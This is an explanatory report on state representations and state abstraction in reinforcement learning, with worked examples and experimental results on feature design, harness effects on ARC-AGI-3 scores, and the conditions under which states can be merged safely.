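# State abstraction and engineered state representations in reinforcement learning

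## What is a state representation, and what does its designer decide?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on, such as a simulated board game or a real kitchen, is its environment. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new situation.

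The description the agent receives is its state representation, and somebody has to choose it. A robot vacuum cleaner could receive every pixel from its camera, a floor plan showing its position, or three numbers. Researchers have built many methods that learn the description automatically, but Echchahed and Castro (2025) note in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that engineers in robotics and autonomous driving often still design it by hand. The choice affects how fast the agent learns, how good its behaviour can get, and which behaviour the reward favours. The last effect is harder to see, and the later part of this report covers it.

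### The decision problem

The standard mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) lists its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a discount factor and a rule for where the process starts.

Suppose a household robot vacuums a flat. A state is one complete configuration of the flat: where the robot is, how full its battery is, which floors are dirty, and who is in which room. The actions are what the robot can do next, such as drive forward or switch on its brushes. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, driving toward the door usually takes the robot through it, but occasionally the robot hits a shoe instead. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each such step.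 The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it receives. It may be random, so π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in s. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. The Q-value is the same quantity with the first action fixed in advance: take action a now, then follow the policy. In symbols,

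$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\bigr],\qquad V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Q* is the Q-value under the best policy. It satisfies the same equation, with the value of the next state replaced by the largest Q* available there. Suppose the robot is in the hall, entering the living room earns nothing, and vacuuming it on the next step earns 1 and ends the task. With γ = 0.9, Q* for entering is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Waiting in the hall first only delays this by one step, so Q* for waiting is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that has learned Q* doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can choose the action with the highest Q* in its current state.

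The word "Markov" puts a condition on the states. A state description is Markov when the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and earlier history adds nothing:

$$\Pr(s_{t+1},r_t\mid s_t,a_t)=\Pr(s_{t+1},r_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t).$$

A description that gives the robot's position but not its speed fails this test, because the last two positions predict the next one better than the last position alone. Most of the theory requires a state that passes the test. When the state passes, a policy that uses only the current state can do as well as one that uses the full history.

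### Selecting, computing and merging

The raw state, also called the ground state, is the full description of the environment at one moment, before the designer has mapped it to anything. "Full" is relative, because a simulator leaves out details such as carpet fibres. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) point out that nobody has access to the true configuration of the world, so anyone who writes down an MDP has already used a representation, usually without mentioning it.

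A representation, written φ, is a function that turns raw states or sensor readings into the input for some part of the system. Each component of its output is a feature, such as a distance, a count, or a flag for "battery low". Designers do three different things when they write φ, and people often treat them as one.

Selecting means passing some inputs on and dropping others. The robot gets its position and battery level but not the colour of the walls.

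Computing means deriving a new quantity from the inputs. For example, a designer can use the robot's position and a map to compute its distance to the charging dock. This can make a fact easier to use, but it adds no information.

φ merges raw states when it maps several of them to the same output, so whatever receives the output must treat them alike. A φ that does this is a state abstraction. Abel (2019), in *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*, adds that there are typically far fewer abstract states than raw ones. He gives the example of a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. The agent's sideways position doesn't affect the best route, so φ can keep only the distance along the hall, which reduces a grid of N × M cells to M abstract states.

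Whether the first two operations also merge states depends on the details. Dropping an input merges states if that input can vary while all the others stay fixed, so dropping a Fahrenheit temperature merges nothing if the same temperature in Celsius remains. Replacing the robot's position with its distance to the dock merges all positions equally far from the dock, whereas adding the distance and keeping the position merges nothing. To understand a representation, one therefore has to ask which raw states it makes indistinguishable, as well as which features it includes.

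The choice of φ can matter even when φ merges no states. Vereecken and colleagues use the term "ground representation" for a map that gives every raw state its own label, and illustrate it with a U-shaped corridor of five cells. A designer can number the cells from 1 to 5 or give them the coordinates (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (3,2) and (3,1). Both schemes carry the same information, but coordinates also imply distances between cells, which are misleading here. The two ends of the corridor are 2 units apart in a straight line but four steps apart through the corridor, while (3,2) is about 2.24 units from the first cell but only three steps away. This doesn't affect a table with one entry per state, but it may affect a neural network, which tends to apply what it has learned about one input to similar inputs.

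### One missing input in three places

A working system has more than one component that uses a description of the world, though so far φ has meant only what the agent receives. Abel's diagram shows this textbook picture, in which each raw state passes through φ, the agent learns from the output, and the environment computes transitions and rewards from the raw state. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, separates two roles: states are the basis for making choices, and rewards are the basis for evaluating them. A third role is planning, in which the agent tries out sequences of actions in an internal model before it acts. Echchahed and Castro make this distinction for learned representations, which can be used to make decisions directly or as part of a world model for planning.

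φ can therefore stand at the input to the policy, at the input to the reward function, or in the state space of the planning model. A designer may use a different φ in each place, and the same omission has a different effect in each.

The vacuuming robot's state representation could leave out whether a person is in the living room. In this example, with invented numbers, someone is there 30 per cent of the time. Vacuuming gives a reward of 1, but vacuuming with a person present also incurs a penalty of 4, for a total of −3. Skipping the room gives 0. With the full description, the best policy is to vacuum the room when it is empty and skip it when it is occupied, for an average reward of 0.7 per visit.

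**The policy's input.** Now the robot has to behave the same way whether or not someone is there, assuming that nothing else it receives gives the person away. Always vacuuming averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2, so the best it can do is never vacuum, and the floor stays dirty. If someone were there only 10 per cent of the time, always vacuuming would average 0.6 and would be the best policy, even though it would disturb a person on one visit in ten. The penalty still counts in training in both cases, but the robot can't respond to it case by case.

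**The reward function's input.** This time the robot's camera detects the person perfectly well, but the code that computes the reward reads only the dirt sensor. Vacuuming earns 1 regardless, so the best policy is to vacuum regardless. The recorded average rises from 0.7 to 1, while by the original count, with the penalty included, it has fallen to −0.2. Someone reading the training log would conclude that the robot had improved. (What happens in general when designers compute rewards from features has its own section later.)

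**The planning model.** Here the policy at the living-room door receives the full description and turns back when it should, and the reward function is complete too. Only the planner, which decides from the hall whether the trip is worthwhile, works with a model in which "dirty room, empty" and "dirty room, occupied" are a single abstract state z. Such a model needs transition probabilities for z, and the usual recipe, which Abel sets out, is a weighted average over the raw states inside it:

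$$T_{\phi}(z'\mid z,a)=\sum_{s\in z}w(s)\sum_{s'\in z'}T(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \sum_{s\in z}w(s)=1.$$

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the model predicts that a trip ends in a clean room with probability 0.7. If the penalty for battery use is 0.1 per trip, the trip is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the planner sends the robot. The robot finds someone on the sofa and turns back. A minute later the planner uses the same model, gets 0.6 again and sends the robot back. People on a sofa tend to stay there, however, and if the chance that the room has emptied in that minute is 5 per cent, the second trip is actually worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05. The robot never vacuums around anyone, but it keeps making trips to the occupied room all evening.

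### When the past starts to matter

The pacing robot would have done better if it had remembered its last trip. If the state had included the person's presence, that memory would have added nothing. Merging the states destroyed the Markov property, because the past now held useful information that the current state lacked.

Vereecken and colleagues give a very small example. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Action a then leads from 2a to state 3 with reward 0, and from 2b to state 4 with reward 1. If 2a and 2b are merged, the probability that action a in the merged state leads to state 3 is 1 if the previous action was a, and 0 if it was b. The expected reward also depends on the previous action, so no single value is correct for either quantity, and a weighted average only gives a number between the two correct values.

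The compromise also depends on the agent's behaviour. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) works through a four-state process in which φ merges two states. If the agent acts at random, it is in each of the two equally often, and the model gives a probability of 0.5 for a transition that is certain given one more step of history. An agent that acts differently visits the two states in different proportions, so the correct weights change. Likewise, once the robot above starts pacing, someone is on the sofa on far more than 30 per cent of its visits.

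Sensors can cause the same problem even when φ discards nothing. An observation is what the sensors or the simulator deliver, and it may contain less information than the raw state. The robot's camera, for example, cannot see through walls. This is called partial observation, and it is modeled as a partially observable MDP (POMDP). In the version that Echchahed and Castro use, an observation function maps each state to an observation, while transitions and rewards still depend on the true state. Allen and colleagues point out that an abstraction that merges states can introduce partial observability into a problem that had none. The learning algorithm cannot distinguish this from a sensor limitation, but the designer has to fix the two differently. The designer can restore a fact that φ discarded by editing the code, whereas a fact that no sensor picked up requires a new sensor or has to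 be inferred from the history.

Inferring it means letting φ read the history as well as the latest observation. The simplest way is to join the last few observations into one input. Agents that play Atari games often do this with video frames, which is called frame stacking, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. But a fixed window does not always reach back far enough. In Allen and colleagues' four-state example, an agent can repeat one action any number of times, N, inside the merged state. To know which raw state it is in, it must then remember what happened N + 1 steps ago.

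Keeping the whole history is also impractical, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task and the agent sees most of them only a few times. The agent needs a summary of the history instead. *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (2021) gives the example of a helper robot that has gone through every kitchen cabinet since the morning, where the shopping list is a feature of that history. *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022) states that a summary is good enough if any two histories it maps to the same state have the same probabilities for what comes next, for every action. The shopping list meets this condition if nothing else about the morning affects what happens from then on.

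A map φ that merges more states can preserve the Markov property even when one that merges fewer breaks it. In Abel's hallway, suppose φ merges the cells of one row only and leaves the rest of the grid alone. When the agent steps forward out of that row, the column it lands in depends on where it entered, which the merged state no longer records. If φ merges every row in the same way, the map is Markov, because the next row depends only on the current row and the action, and there is no column left to predict. The amount of information φ keeps therefore does not determine whether merging is safe, and a later section sets out the conditions that do.

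## How do engineers build state representations, and how much do they speed up learning?

*Observation Space Matters* (Kim and Ha, 2020) describes how roboticists usually choose an agent's inputs. They start with the raw sensor readings, add inputs based on prior knowledge, and revise the list until training goes well. These revisions use a few operations, and a small grid problem can show how each one changes the amount of experience an agent needs to learn.

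### Counting table entries

Suppose the vacuuming robot works on an open floor of 10 × 10 cells. It earns a reward each time it vacuums, and for now every cell is always equally dusty. It has to get back to its charging dock before the battery runs out, and somebody moves the dock between runs. The robot receives its own cell, the dock's cell, the battery charge in whole per cent from 1 to 100, and the colour of the walls, which is one of five. It can move in four directions or vacuum, and each action uses 1 per cent of the battery.

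The simplest learner keeps a table with one Q-value for each pair of state and action, 25 million entries here. It updates an entry only when it takes that action in that state, so what it learns between green walls doesn't carry over to white ones. Even if ten tries per entry were enough, it would need 250 million steps.

Dropping the wall colour divides the table by five, but changing the frame of reference shrinks it much more. The state only needs to record how many cells away the dock is in each direction, not where the robot and dock are on the floor plan. East–west and north–south offsets each run from −9 to 9, so 19 × 19 = 361 pairs of offsets replace 10,000 pairs of positions. A robot that has learned to reach a dock three cells to its west can then do so anywhere on the floor.

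Discretising means dividing a fine-grained quantity into bands. Replacing 100 levels of battery charge with four bands makes the table 25 times smaller, but the robot can't distinguish 25 per cent from 5 per cent because both fall in the lowest band. To be safe, it has to head home at 25 per cent, even from the cell next to the dock.

Engineers can solve this problem by computing the number of moves to the dock from the offset and comparing it with the charge. This gives a single flag that indicates whether the robot can act once more and still get home. The flag has two values instead of four, and it lets the robot stay out until the last safe step.

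| What the agent receives | Entries in the table |
|---|---|
| All readings | 100 × 100 × 100 × 5 × 5 = 25,000,000 |
| No wall colour | 100 × 100 × 100 × 5 = 5,000,000 |
| Offset to the dock instead of two positions | 361 × 100 × 5 = 180,500 |
| Four battery bands instead of 100 levels | 361 × 4 × 5 = 7,220 |
| Spare-battery flag instead of bands | 361 × 2 × 5 = 3,610 |

At ten tries per entry, the last version needs 36,100 steps. Replacing the offset with the distance to the dock would leave only 19 × 2 × 5 = 190 entries, but the state would no longer include the dock's direction.

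Stacking past frames makes the table larger but can still save data. Suppose a robot should keep out of the way of a person walking through the room. The person's current cell doesn't show their direction, just as a single video frame doesn't show the ball's, and more experience can't make up for that. If people move at most one cell per step, adding their previous cell multiplies the table's size by at most five, because they were either in the same cell or in one of its four neighbours.

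A summary of history is useful when the relevant facts lie further back. If vacuumed cells now stay clean, the robot has to keep track of where it has been. A complete map of clean and dusty cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, about 10³⁰. A count of the cleaned cells has only 101 and helps the robot decide when to stop. An arrow to the nearest dusty cell helps it decide where to go and has ten values (eight directions plus "here" and "none left").

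In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification*, Witmeur, Cruz and colleagues (2026) train an agent to drive a mechanical or electrical system through as many different states as possible, to collect data for modelling it. A grid records the visited states, but its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so a small neural network compresses it. The agent receives the compressed grid along with the current state, the previous state and its last action. Witmeur and colleagues chose these inputs by training agents on several candidate sets and comparing the rewards.

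Engineers usually measure how much a state representation speeds up learning by training agents with and without it and comparing the results. Counting table entries gives only a rough estimate, because most current agents use a neural network instead of a table. A network generalises to similar states, and it may also learn without help to work out the offset between two positions or to ignore the colour of the walls.

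### Three sensors for an inspection spacecraft

*Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* (Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2025) reports the most detailed recent experiment, with 110 agents trained on one simulated task. Each agent steers a small spacecraft around another one until it has inspected 99 points on the other's surface. A point counts only if it is in view and sunlit.

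The agent always receives its position and velocity. Hamilton and colleagues also use three short summaries, which they call sensors. These are a count of the inspected points, the angle of the Sun, and an arrow toward the nearest cluster of uninspected points. The agent could instead receive 99 flags marking which points it has inspected, but that would enlarge the network and wouldn't carry over to a target with more points.

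They trained agents with all eight combinations of these sensors, and with three more versions that changed the frame of reference. They trained each of the 11 versions ten times for 5 million steps, changing only the random seed. Each trained agent then flew 100 test episodes, in which it gained 0.1 for each new point, lost 1 for a crash, and lost 0.1 for each metre per second of velocity change, which stands for fuel. The results below are averages over the middle half of the episodes, so that outliers don't distort them.

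| Sensors | Reward | Points inspected | Complete inspections | Fuel (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 98.7 | 83% | 13.6 |
| Count | 3.26 | 90.1 | 4% | 56.3 |
| Sun angle | 7.55 | 90.9 | 16% | 8.2 |
| Arrow | 8.21 | 96.3 | 58% | 9.5 |
| Count, Sun angle | 3.22 | 85.8 | 0% | 52.8 |
| Count, arrow | 8.70 | 92.4 | 28% | 4.8 |
| Sun angle, arrow | 9.32 | 98.3 | 71% | 3.2 |
| All three | 8.98 | 96.8 | 48% | 5.2 |

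Agents with the Sun angle and the arrow earned the most reward. They used about a quarter as much fuel as agents without sensors, and their episodes were more than 40 per cent shorter. They also learned to save fuel much earlier in training. The agents without sensors completed the inspection most often, but missing a point lowers the reward by the same amount as using 1 m/s of fuel, so saving 10 m/s easily outweighs an occasional missed point. An operator who needs every point covered might prefer the agents without sensors.

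On its own, the count greatly reduced reward. Agents that received it still inspected about 90 points, but they used four times as much fuel as agents without sensors, which accounts for most of the lost reward. A count contains no direction, which explains why it wouldn't help but not why it did harm, since an agent could have ignored it. Like the other sensors, the count sped up training during the first million steps, but in some combinations it had stopped further progress by 2 million. Kim and Ha suspect that an input does harm when it dominates early learning but has little relevance in the long run. The count fits that description, although neither study tests the idea.

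The value of each sensor also depended on the others. Adding the Sun angle alone lowered the reward from 8.00 to 7.55, but adding it when the agent already had the arrow raised the reward from 8.21 to 9.32. Even the count helped agents that had only the arrow, though it hurt those that also had the Sun angle. The task's original designers had added sensors one at a time, never removed any, and ended up with all three, the second-best combination.

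The frame of reference made little difference. The original inputs put the inspected spacecraft at the origin, and Hamilton and colleagues tried moving the origin to the agent for some or all inputs. Rewards in the four versions ranged from 9.28 to 9.38. The agent-centred versions had a slight early lead, which disappeared by 2 million steps.

The saving was large in the grid example because the new frame replaced two positions with one offset, which merged many states. In the spacecraft task, one spacecraft was already at the origin, so moving the origin only reverses the signs of position and velocity, which a network learns quickly. Hamilton and colleagues expect a larger effect if the agent also has to control its rotation, because the conversion between frames would then change whenever the agent turns. They leave that comparison to future work.

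### Letting a program choose the inputs

If how useful an input is depends on the other inputs, engineers can't judge inputs one by one, and there are soon too many combinations to try by hand. Kim and Ha therefore automated the search. They used four simulated robots from a standard benchmark: a double pendulum on a cart, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". They changed only the inputs and trained every version with ten random seeds.

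Their manual comparisons gave them a starting point. On the three robots that move along the ground, agents with only raw joint and motion readings learned slowest on average, and adding the body's height and velocity helped noticeably. Adding a short history helped slightly, mostly when the agent had only raw readings. Foot contact flags made little difference, although classical walking controllers rely on them. Joint angles and Cartesian coordinates worked about equally well, which matches the spacecraft result on frames. Including the hopper's horizontal position clearly slowed learning (a later section covers why removing an input can help).

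The search starts from the raw readings and adds a random group of related inputs, such as all contact flags. It then trains an agent for 200,000 steps, or 30,000 for the pendulum, and keeps the group only if the agent scores higher than before. To find useless inputs, the search trains another agent while randomly blanking some of its inputs, so that the agent doesn't depend on any single one. It then replaces one input at a time with random values. If the score doesn't fall, the search can remove that input.

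The test's result depends on how many inputs are blanked. When Kim and Ha blanked 10 per cent, scrambling the hopper's horizontal position raised its score from 1,051 to 1,451, so the test correctly marked that input as harmful. When they blanked 1 per cent, the same scrambling cut the score from 2,685 to 983. The test would have kept the harmful input because that agent had come to rely on it.

Learning with the chosen inputs was at least as fast as with the raw readings or the benchmark's standard inputs. The search kept body velocity in nine of ten searches for the hopper, all ten for the walker and seven for the half-cheetah. It kept contact flags in none of the hopper searches, three of the walker searches and two of the half-cheetah searches. But for the half-cheetah, a plain list of positions and velocities that Kim and Ha had already tried by hand worked better than the inputs the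 search chose. They suspect that the search adds redundant inputs too readily for a robot that hardly needs to balance. The search also takes a lot of computation, since each candidate set requires its own training run.

Single comparisons from other fields vary just as much. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), agents that received only the depth of the terrain succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time, because the shape of the ground doesn't reliably reveal the state of the obstacle. In contrast, the agent in *MOON-RL* (2026) didn't benefit from extra information. It looks for designs that balance several objectives, and it receives only its position relative to those objectives. Adding the design itself lengthened the input but didn't improve results on the one benchmark in the comparison.

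Wolgast and Nieße (2025), in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, searched over environment designs for a task in which the agent chooses settings for generators and other equipment in a power grid, keeping costs low and all lines and voltages within their limits. Each design consisted of 15 choices about the reward, training data, actions and inputs. Five of these choices were whether to add a particular group of redundant inputs, such as voltages or line loads. These inputs are redundant because, for a fixed grid layout, the power at each node determines them.

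For each of five grid problems, the search tried 100 designs with three training runs each, for a total of 1,500 runs. Wolgast and Nieße compared the best designs with the rest under four different criteria. Depending on the criterion, only two to five of the design choices made a statistically significant difference. At the 5 per cent threshold they used, chance alone would produce on average a little under one significant result per criterion.

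Line loads and voltage magnitudes were among the significant choices, mainly for keeping the grid within its limits. The limits apply to these quantities, so an agent that doesn't receive them has to learn the relevant physics. Computing them from other inputs adds no information, but it seems to have made the network's task easier. The search changed many choices at once, so it doesn't show how much these inputs sped up learning.

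Wolgast and Nieße also retrained selected designs for longer on two of the problems, using the original learning algorithm and a different one. With the original algorithm, the selected designs did better than a hand-made design on both cost and staying within limits. With the other algorithm, one of them kept the grid almost perfectly within its limits but had the worst costs of the four combinations on that problem. They compare this to overfitting, because the design had partly adapted to the algorithm used to test it. Inputs that an engineer tunes by hand could adapt to an algorithm in the same way.

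### Hand-built features for games

The best-known earlier examples come from games. In 2015, an agent called DQN learned to play Atari games from screen images, using a deep neural network that built its own features. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) tested how much of DQN's success they could reproduce with fixed features. Their agent was linear, meaning it learned only one weight per feature and added up the weights of the active features.

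One set of features for Atari games divides the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and records which of 128 colours appear in each, giving 28,672 yes-or-no features. An extended set also records the relative positions of colours anywhere on the screen, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one. After 5,000 practice games of Pong, where a perfect win is 21, programs using the extended set averaged 4.9, compared with −19.2 for the best of four earlier sets. The extended set beat all four in 41 of 53 games.

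Another set of features related colours on the current screen to colours five frames earlier, so the agent could detect movement. This improved the average score in 40 of 49 games. Liang and colleagues then grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into blobs and used the positions of the blobs instead of the pixels. The blob version had the highest average score of the three versions in 29 of the 49 games, but in Asterix the score fell from 8,929 to 4,401, perhaps because the grouping merged separate objects.

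By then the agent had about 115 million possible features, although most never became active. A table would be impractical with this many features because it needs a separate entry for each combination. In a linear agent, a weight learned from a ball and paddle in one corner applies wherever the same pair appears. Learning therefore takes less data when more situations share each learned number, and a larger feature set can increase this sharing.

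Liang and colleagues ran their agent 24 times on each game, and its median score beat DQN's published score in 21 of 49 games. The comparison favoured DQN because its published scores came from a single run per game, using the best network from any point in training. Liang and colleagues still judged their agent slightly worse than DQN overall. Their agent needed much less computation, making 56 to 300 decisions per second on a processor where DQN made about five.

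*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which used structured data on a far larger scale. The system played the team game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019. At each step it received about 16,000 values directly from the game, such as each unit's health and position, instead of pixels. A few of the values were computed for the character it was controlling, including each unit's "distance to me".

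Berner and colleagues give two reasons for using structured data instead of pixels. They wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computation required. Structured data also gave the agent an advantage over human players, who have to click around the map to find information that the agent received in full at every step. Because training on pixels was infeasible, the victory shows that structured data was sufficient but not how much training it saved.

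The inputs also changed during the ten months of training. When the team added new ones, it adjusted the network to initially choose the same actions as before, then continued training. The team made over twenty changes to the system this way, for new inputs and other reasons, without restarting training from scratch.

### What a language model keeps between turns

OpenAI Five kept its memory of a match inside its own network. A language model playing a game instead relies on surrounding software, called a harness, to supply the current screen and some record of earlier turns. The harness therefore does part of what φ does in reinforcement learning, including frame stacking and summarising history. This can matter a lot on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions that scores models by how many actions they need compared with people.

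OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July the benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, though the model could still see past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, which is known as compaction. With both changes, the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI was testing its own model and did not report separate scores for the two changes.

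In September ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested a newer OpenAI model both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The best score was 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between turns and uses compaction. The best Standard score came when the model was set to reason as much as possible before acting. At that setting, the Provider Adapter score was 98.6 per cent. At the next-to-lowest reasoning setting, the model scored 17.5 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.0 per cent with the Provider Adapter. Testing with the Provider Adapter also cost less at the maximum setting, $17,332 against $26,098.

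The model and the games were the same, so the difference came from what the model received and in what form. Between turns, the model lost its own work, such as a half-finished plan that it had not written into its notes. Missing facts about the games probably didn't cause the difference, because ARC Prize says the Standard harness provides everything needed to solve them.

The Provider Adapter both keeps the reasoning and uses compaction, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It also can't separate the effect of losing useful content from that of an unfamiliar format. OpenAI says it trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness also puts them in a situation they rarely encountered in training. Unlike the spacecraft and robot experiments, the comparison doesn't measure how fast an agent learns through training, since the model's weights stay fixed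 while it plays.

Comparing two models also requires using the same harness for both. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

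## When can states be merged without changing the best behaviour?

In the grid example, dropping the wall colour did no harm, but replacing the offset to the dock with the distance would have removed the information the robot needs to choose a direction. Both changes merge states. Researchers have proposed many tests for telling harmless merges from harmful ones, and in 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman sorted them into five rules. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, a short companion paper by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarises the rules and lists what each one guarantees.

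### The five rules

Each rule specifies what raw states must have in common before φ may merge them. Below, s₁ and s₂ are any two raw states that φ merges, R(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and z′ is any abstract state.

The strictest is the model rule. For every action, the two states must give the same expected reward and lead to each abstract state with the same probability:

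$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a),\qquad \sum_{s'\in z'}T(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in z'}T(s'\mid s_2,a)\qquad\text{for all } a, z'.$$

The next raw states can differ, as long as φ merges them too. The cells in one row of the hallway meet this rule because a step forward from any of them ends in the next row.

The all-policies rule compares long-run value instead of single steps. The two states must have the same Q-values whichever policy the agent follows:

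$$Q^{\pi}(s_1,a)=Q^{\pi}(s_2,a)\qquad\text{for all } \pi, a.$$

The Q* rule requires this only for the best policy:

$$Q^{*}(s_1,a)=Q^{*}(s_2,a)\qquad\text{for all } a.$$

Under the best-value rule, some action a* must be best in both states and worth the same in both. The other actions may be worth different amounts:

$$Q^{*}(s_1,a^{*})=\max_a Q^{*}(s_1,a)=\max_a Q^{*}(s_2,a)=Q^{*}(s_2,a^{*}).$$

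The loosest is the best-action rule. Some action must be best in both states, but it can be worth more in one than in the other:

$$Q^{*}(s_1,a^{*})=\max_a Q^{*}(s_1,a),\qquad Q^{*}(s_2,a^{*})=\max_a Q^{*}(s_2,a).$$

If φ merges more than two states, the last two rules require one action that is best in all of them.

Walsh and colleagues compare the three looser rules on a small grid. The agent's state consists of its coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. Two of its four actions only raise the colour or the counter by one, and neither is ever the best action. The penalty for raising the counter is always 1, but the penalty for raising the colour grows with the current colour. Under the Q* rule, φ can drop the counter but not the colour, because the colour affects the value of one of the actions. Under the best-value rule, φ can drop the colour too, because that action is never the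 best one. Under the best-action rule, φ can drop even Y and keep only X. If the colour and the counter can each take d values, the number of states grows with d² before merging, grows with d under the Q* rule, and doesn't depend on d under the two loosest rules.

### Why each rule implies the next

A φ that meets one of these rules also meets all the looser ones. For example, the model rule implies the all-policies rule. With one step left in the episode, two merged states have equal Q-values because their expected rewards are equal. With two steps left, they also lead to the same abstract states with the same probabilities, and the values there are equal by the one-step case, so their Q-values are equal again. The same argument extends to any number of steps.

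The argument only works if "all policies" means all policies that treat merged states alike. Otherwise, a policy could choose well in one of two identical states and badly in the other, and the states leading to them would have different values. In practice, the restriction rules out no policy that the agent could follow, because an agent that receives only φ's output can't tell merged states apart.

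Under the all-policies rule, some optimal policy also treats merged states alike. If a policy treats merged states alike, its Q-values are the same for all states that φ merges, so switching to the highest-valued action in every state gives another such policy that is at least as good. Repeating this step leads to an optimal policy. Its Q-values are Q*, so merged states have the same Q* values and the Q* rule holds.

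If two states have the same Q* for every action, they share a best action and its value, so they satisfy the best-value rule. Any two states that satisfy the best-value rule also satisfy the best-action rule, which requires only a shared best action.

The implications don't hold in reverse. Suppose every action in state p gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode, while every action in state q gives 0 and leads to state r, where the only action gives 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, p and q both have value 0.9 under every policy, but merging them violates the model rule because their immediate rewards differ. Now add a second action in r that gives 0 and ends the episode. Under a policy that chooses it, q has value 0 and p still has value 0.9, so merging them violates the all-policies rule. Merging them still meets the Q* rule, because the best policy never chooses the new action.

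Merging p and q would therefore be fine for finding the best policy but could give a wrong estimate of how well a bad one performs. Engineers often need to estimate how well one policy would do from data collected with another, a task called off-policy evaluation. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) develops separate conditions for ignoring information in that task.

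### What planning and learning can guarantee

A planner that uses φ works with a merged model built from weighted averages. Walsh and colleagues report that under the first four rules, the best policy in the merged model is also best in the original problem, but under the best-action rule it may not be.

The first four rules preserve the best behaviour because they ensure that merged states have the same value under the best policy, so one number per abstract state is correct for every raw state inside it. Whatever weights are used to average over the raw states, the average value of the best action equals its true value, and the average for any other action can't be higher. The best-action rule allows φ to merge states with different values, which can mislead a planner, as a small example shows.

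An agent starts in s0, where action L leads to s1 with reward 0 and action R leads to s2 with reward 0.1. It then takes one more action, and the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action a pays | Action b pays |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | 0 |
| s2 | 0 | −1 |

Action a is best in both s1 and s2, so the best-action rule allows φ to merge them into one abstract state z. In the original problem, L is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and R is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

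In the merged model, both L and R lead to z. If w is the weight on s1, action a in z gives an average reward of w, so L is worth 0.9w and R is worth 0.1 + 0.9w. R is always worth 0.1 more, so the planner picks it and gets 0.1 instead of 0.9. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the model no longer records that L leads to the better state.

φ hasn't ruled out the best policy, since an agent can still choose L in s0 and a in z. There are only four policies to try. L followed by a earns 0.9, R followed by a earns 0.1, L followed by b earns 0, and R followed by b earns −0.8. A search that runs each policy in the real environment and compares the totals would find the best one. Walsh and colleagues likewise note that policy search may still work under the best-action rule.

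Q-learning, a standard method for learning Q* from experience, fails in the same way as the planner. After each step, it moves one table entry toward the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q(z,a)\leftarrow Q(z,a)+\alpha\bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(z',a')-Q(z,a)\bigr].$$

The step size α controls how far the entry moves. In s0, the targets for L and R contain the same value for z, and the target for R is 0.1 higher, so more training doesn't help.

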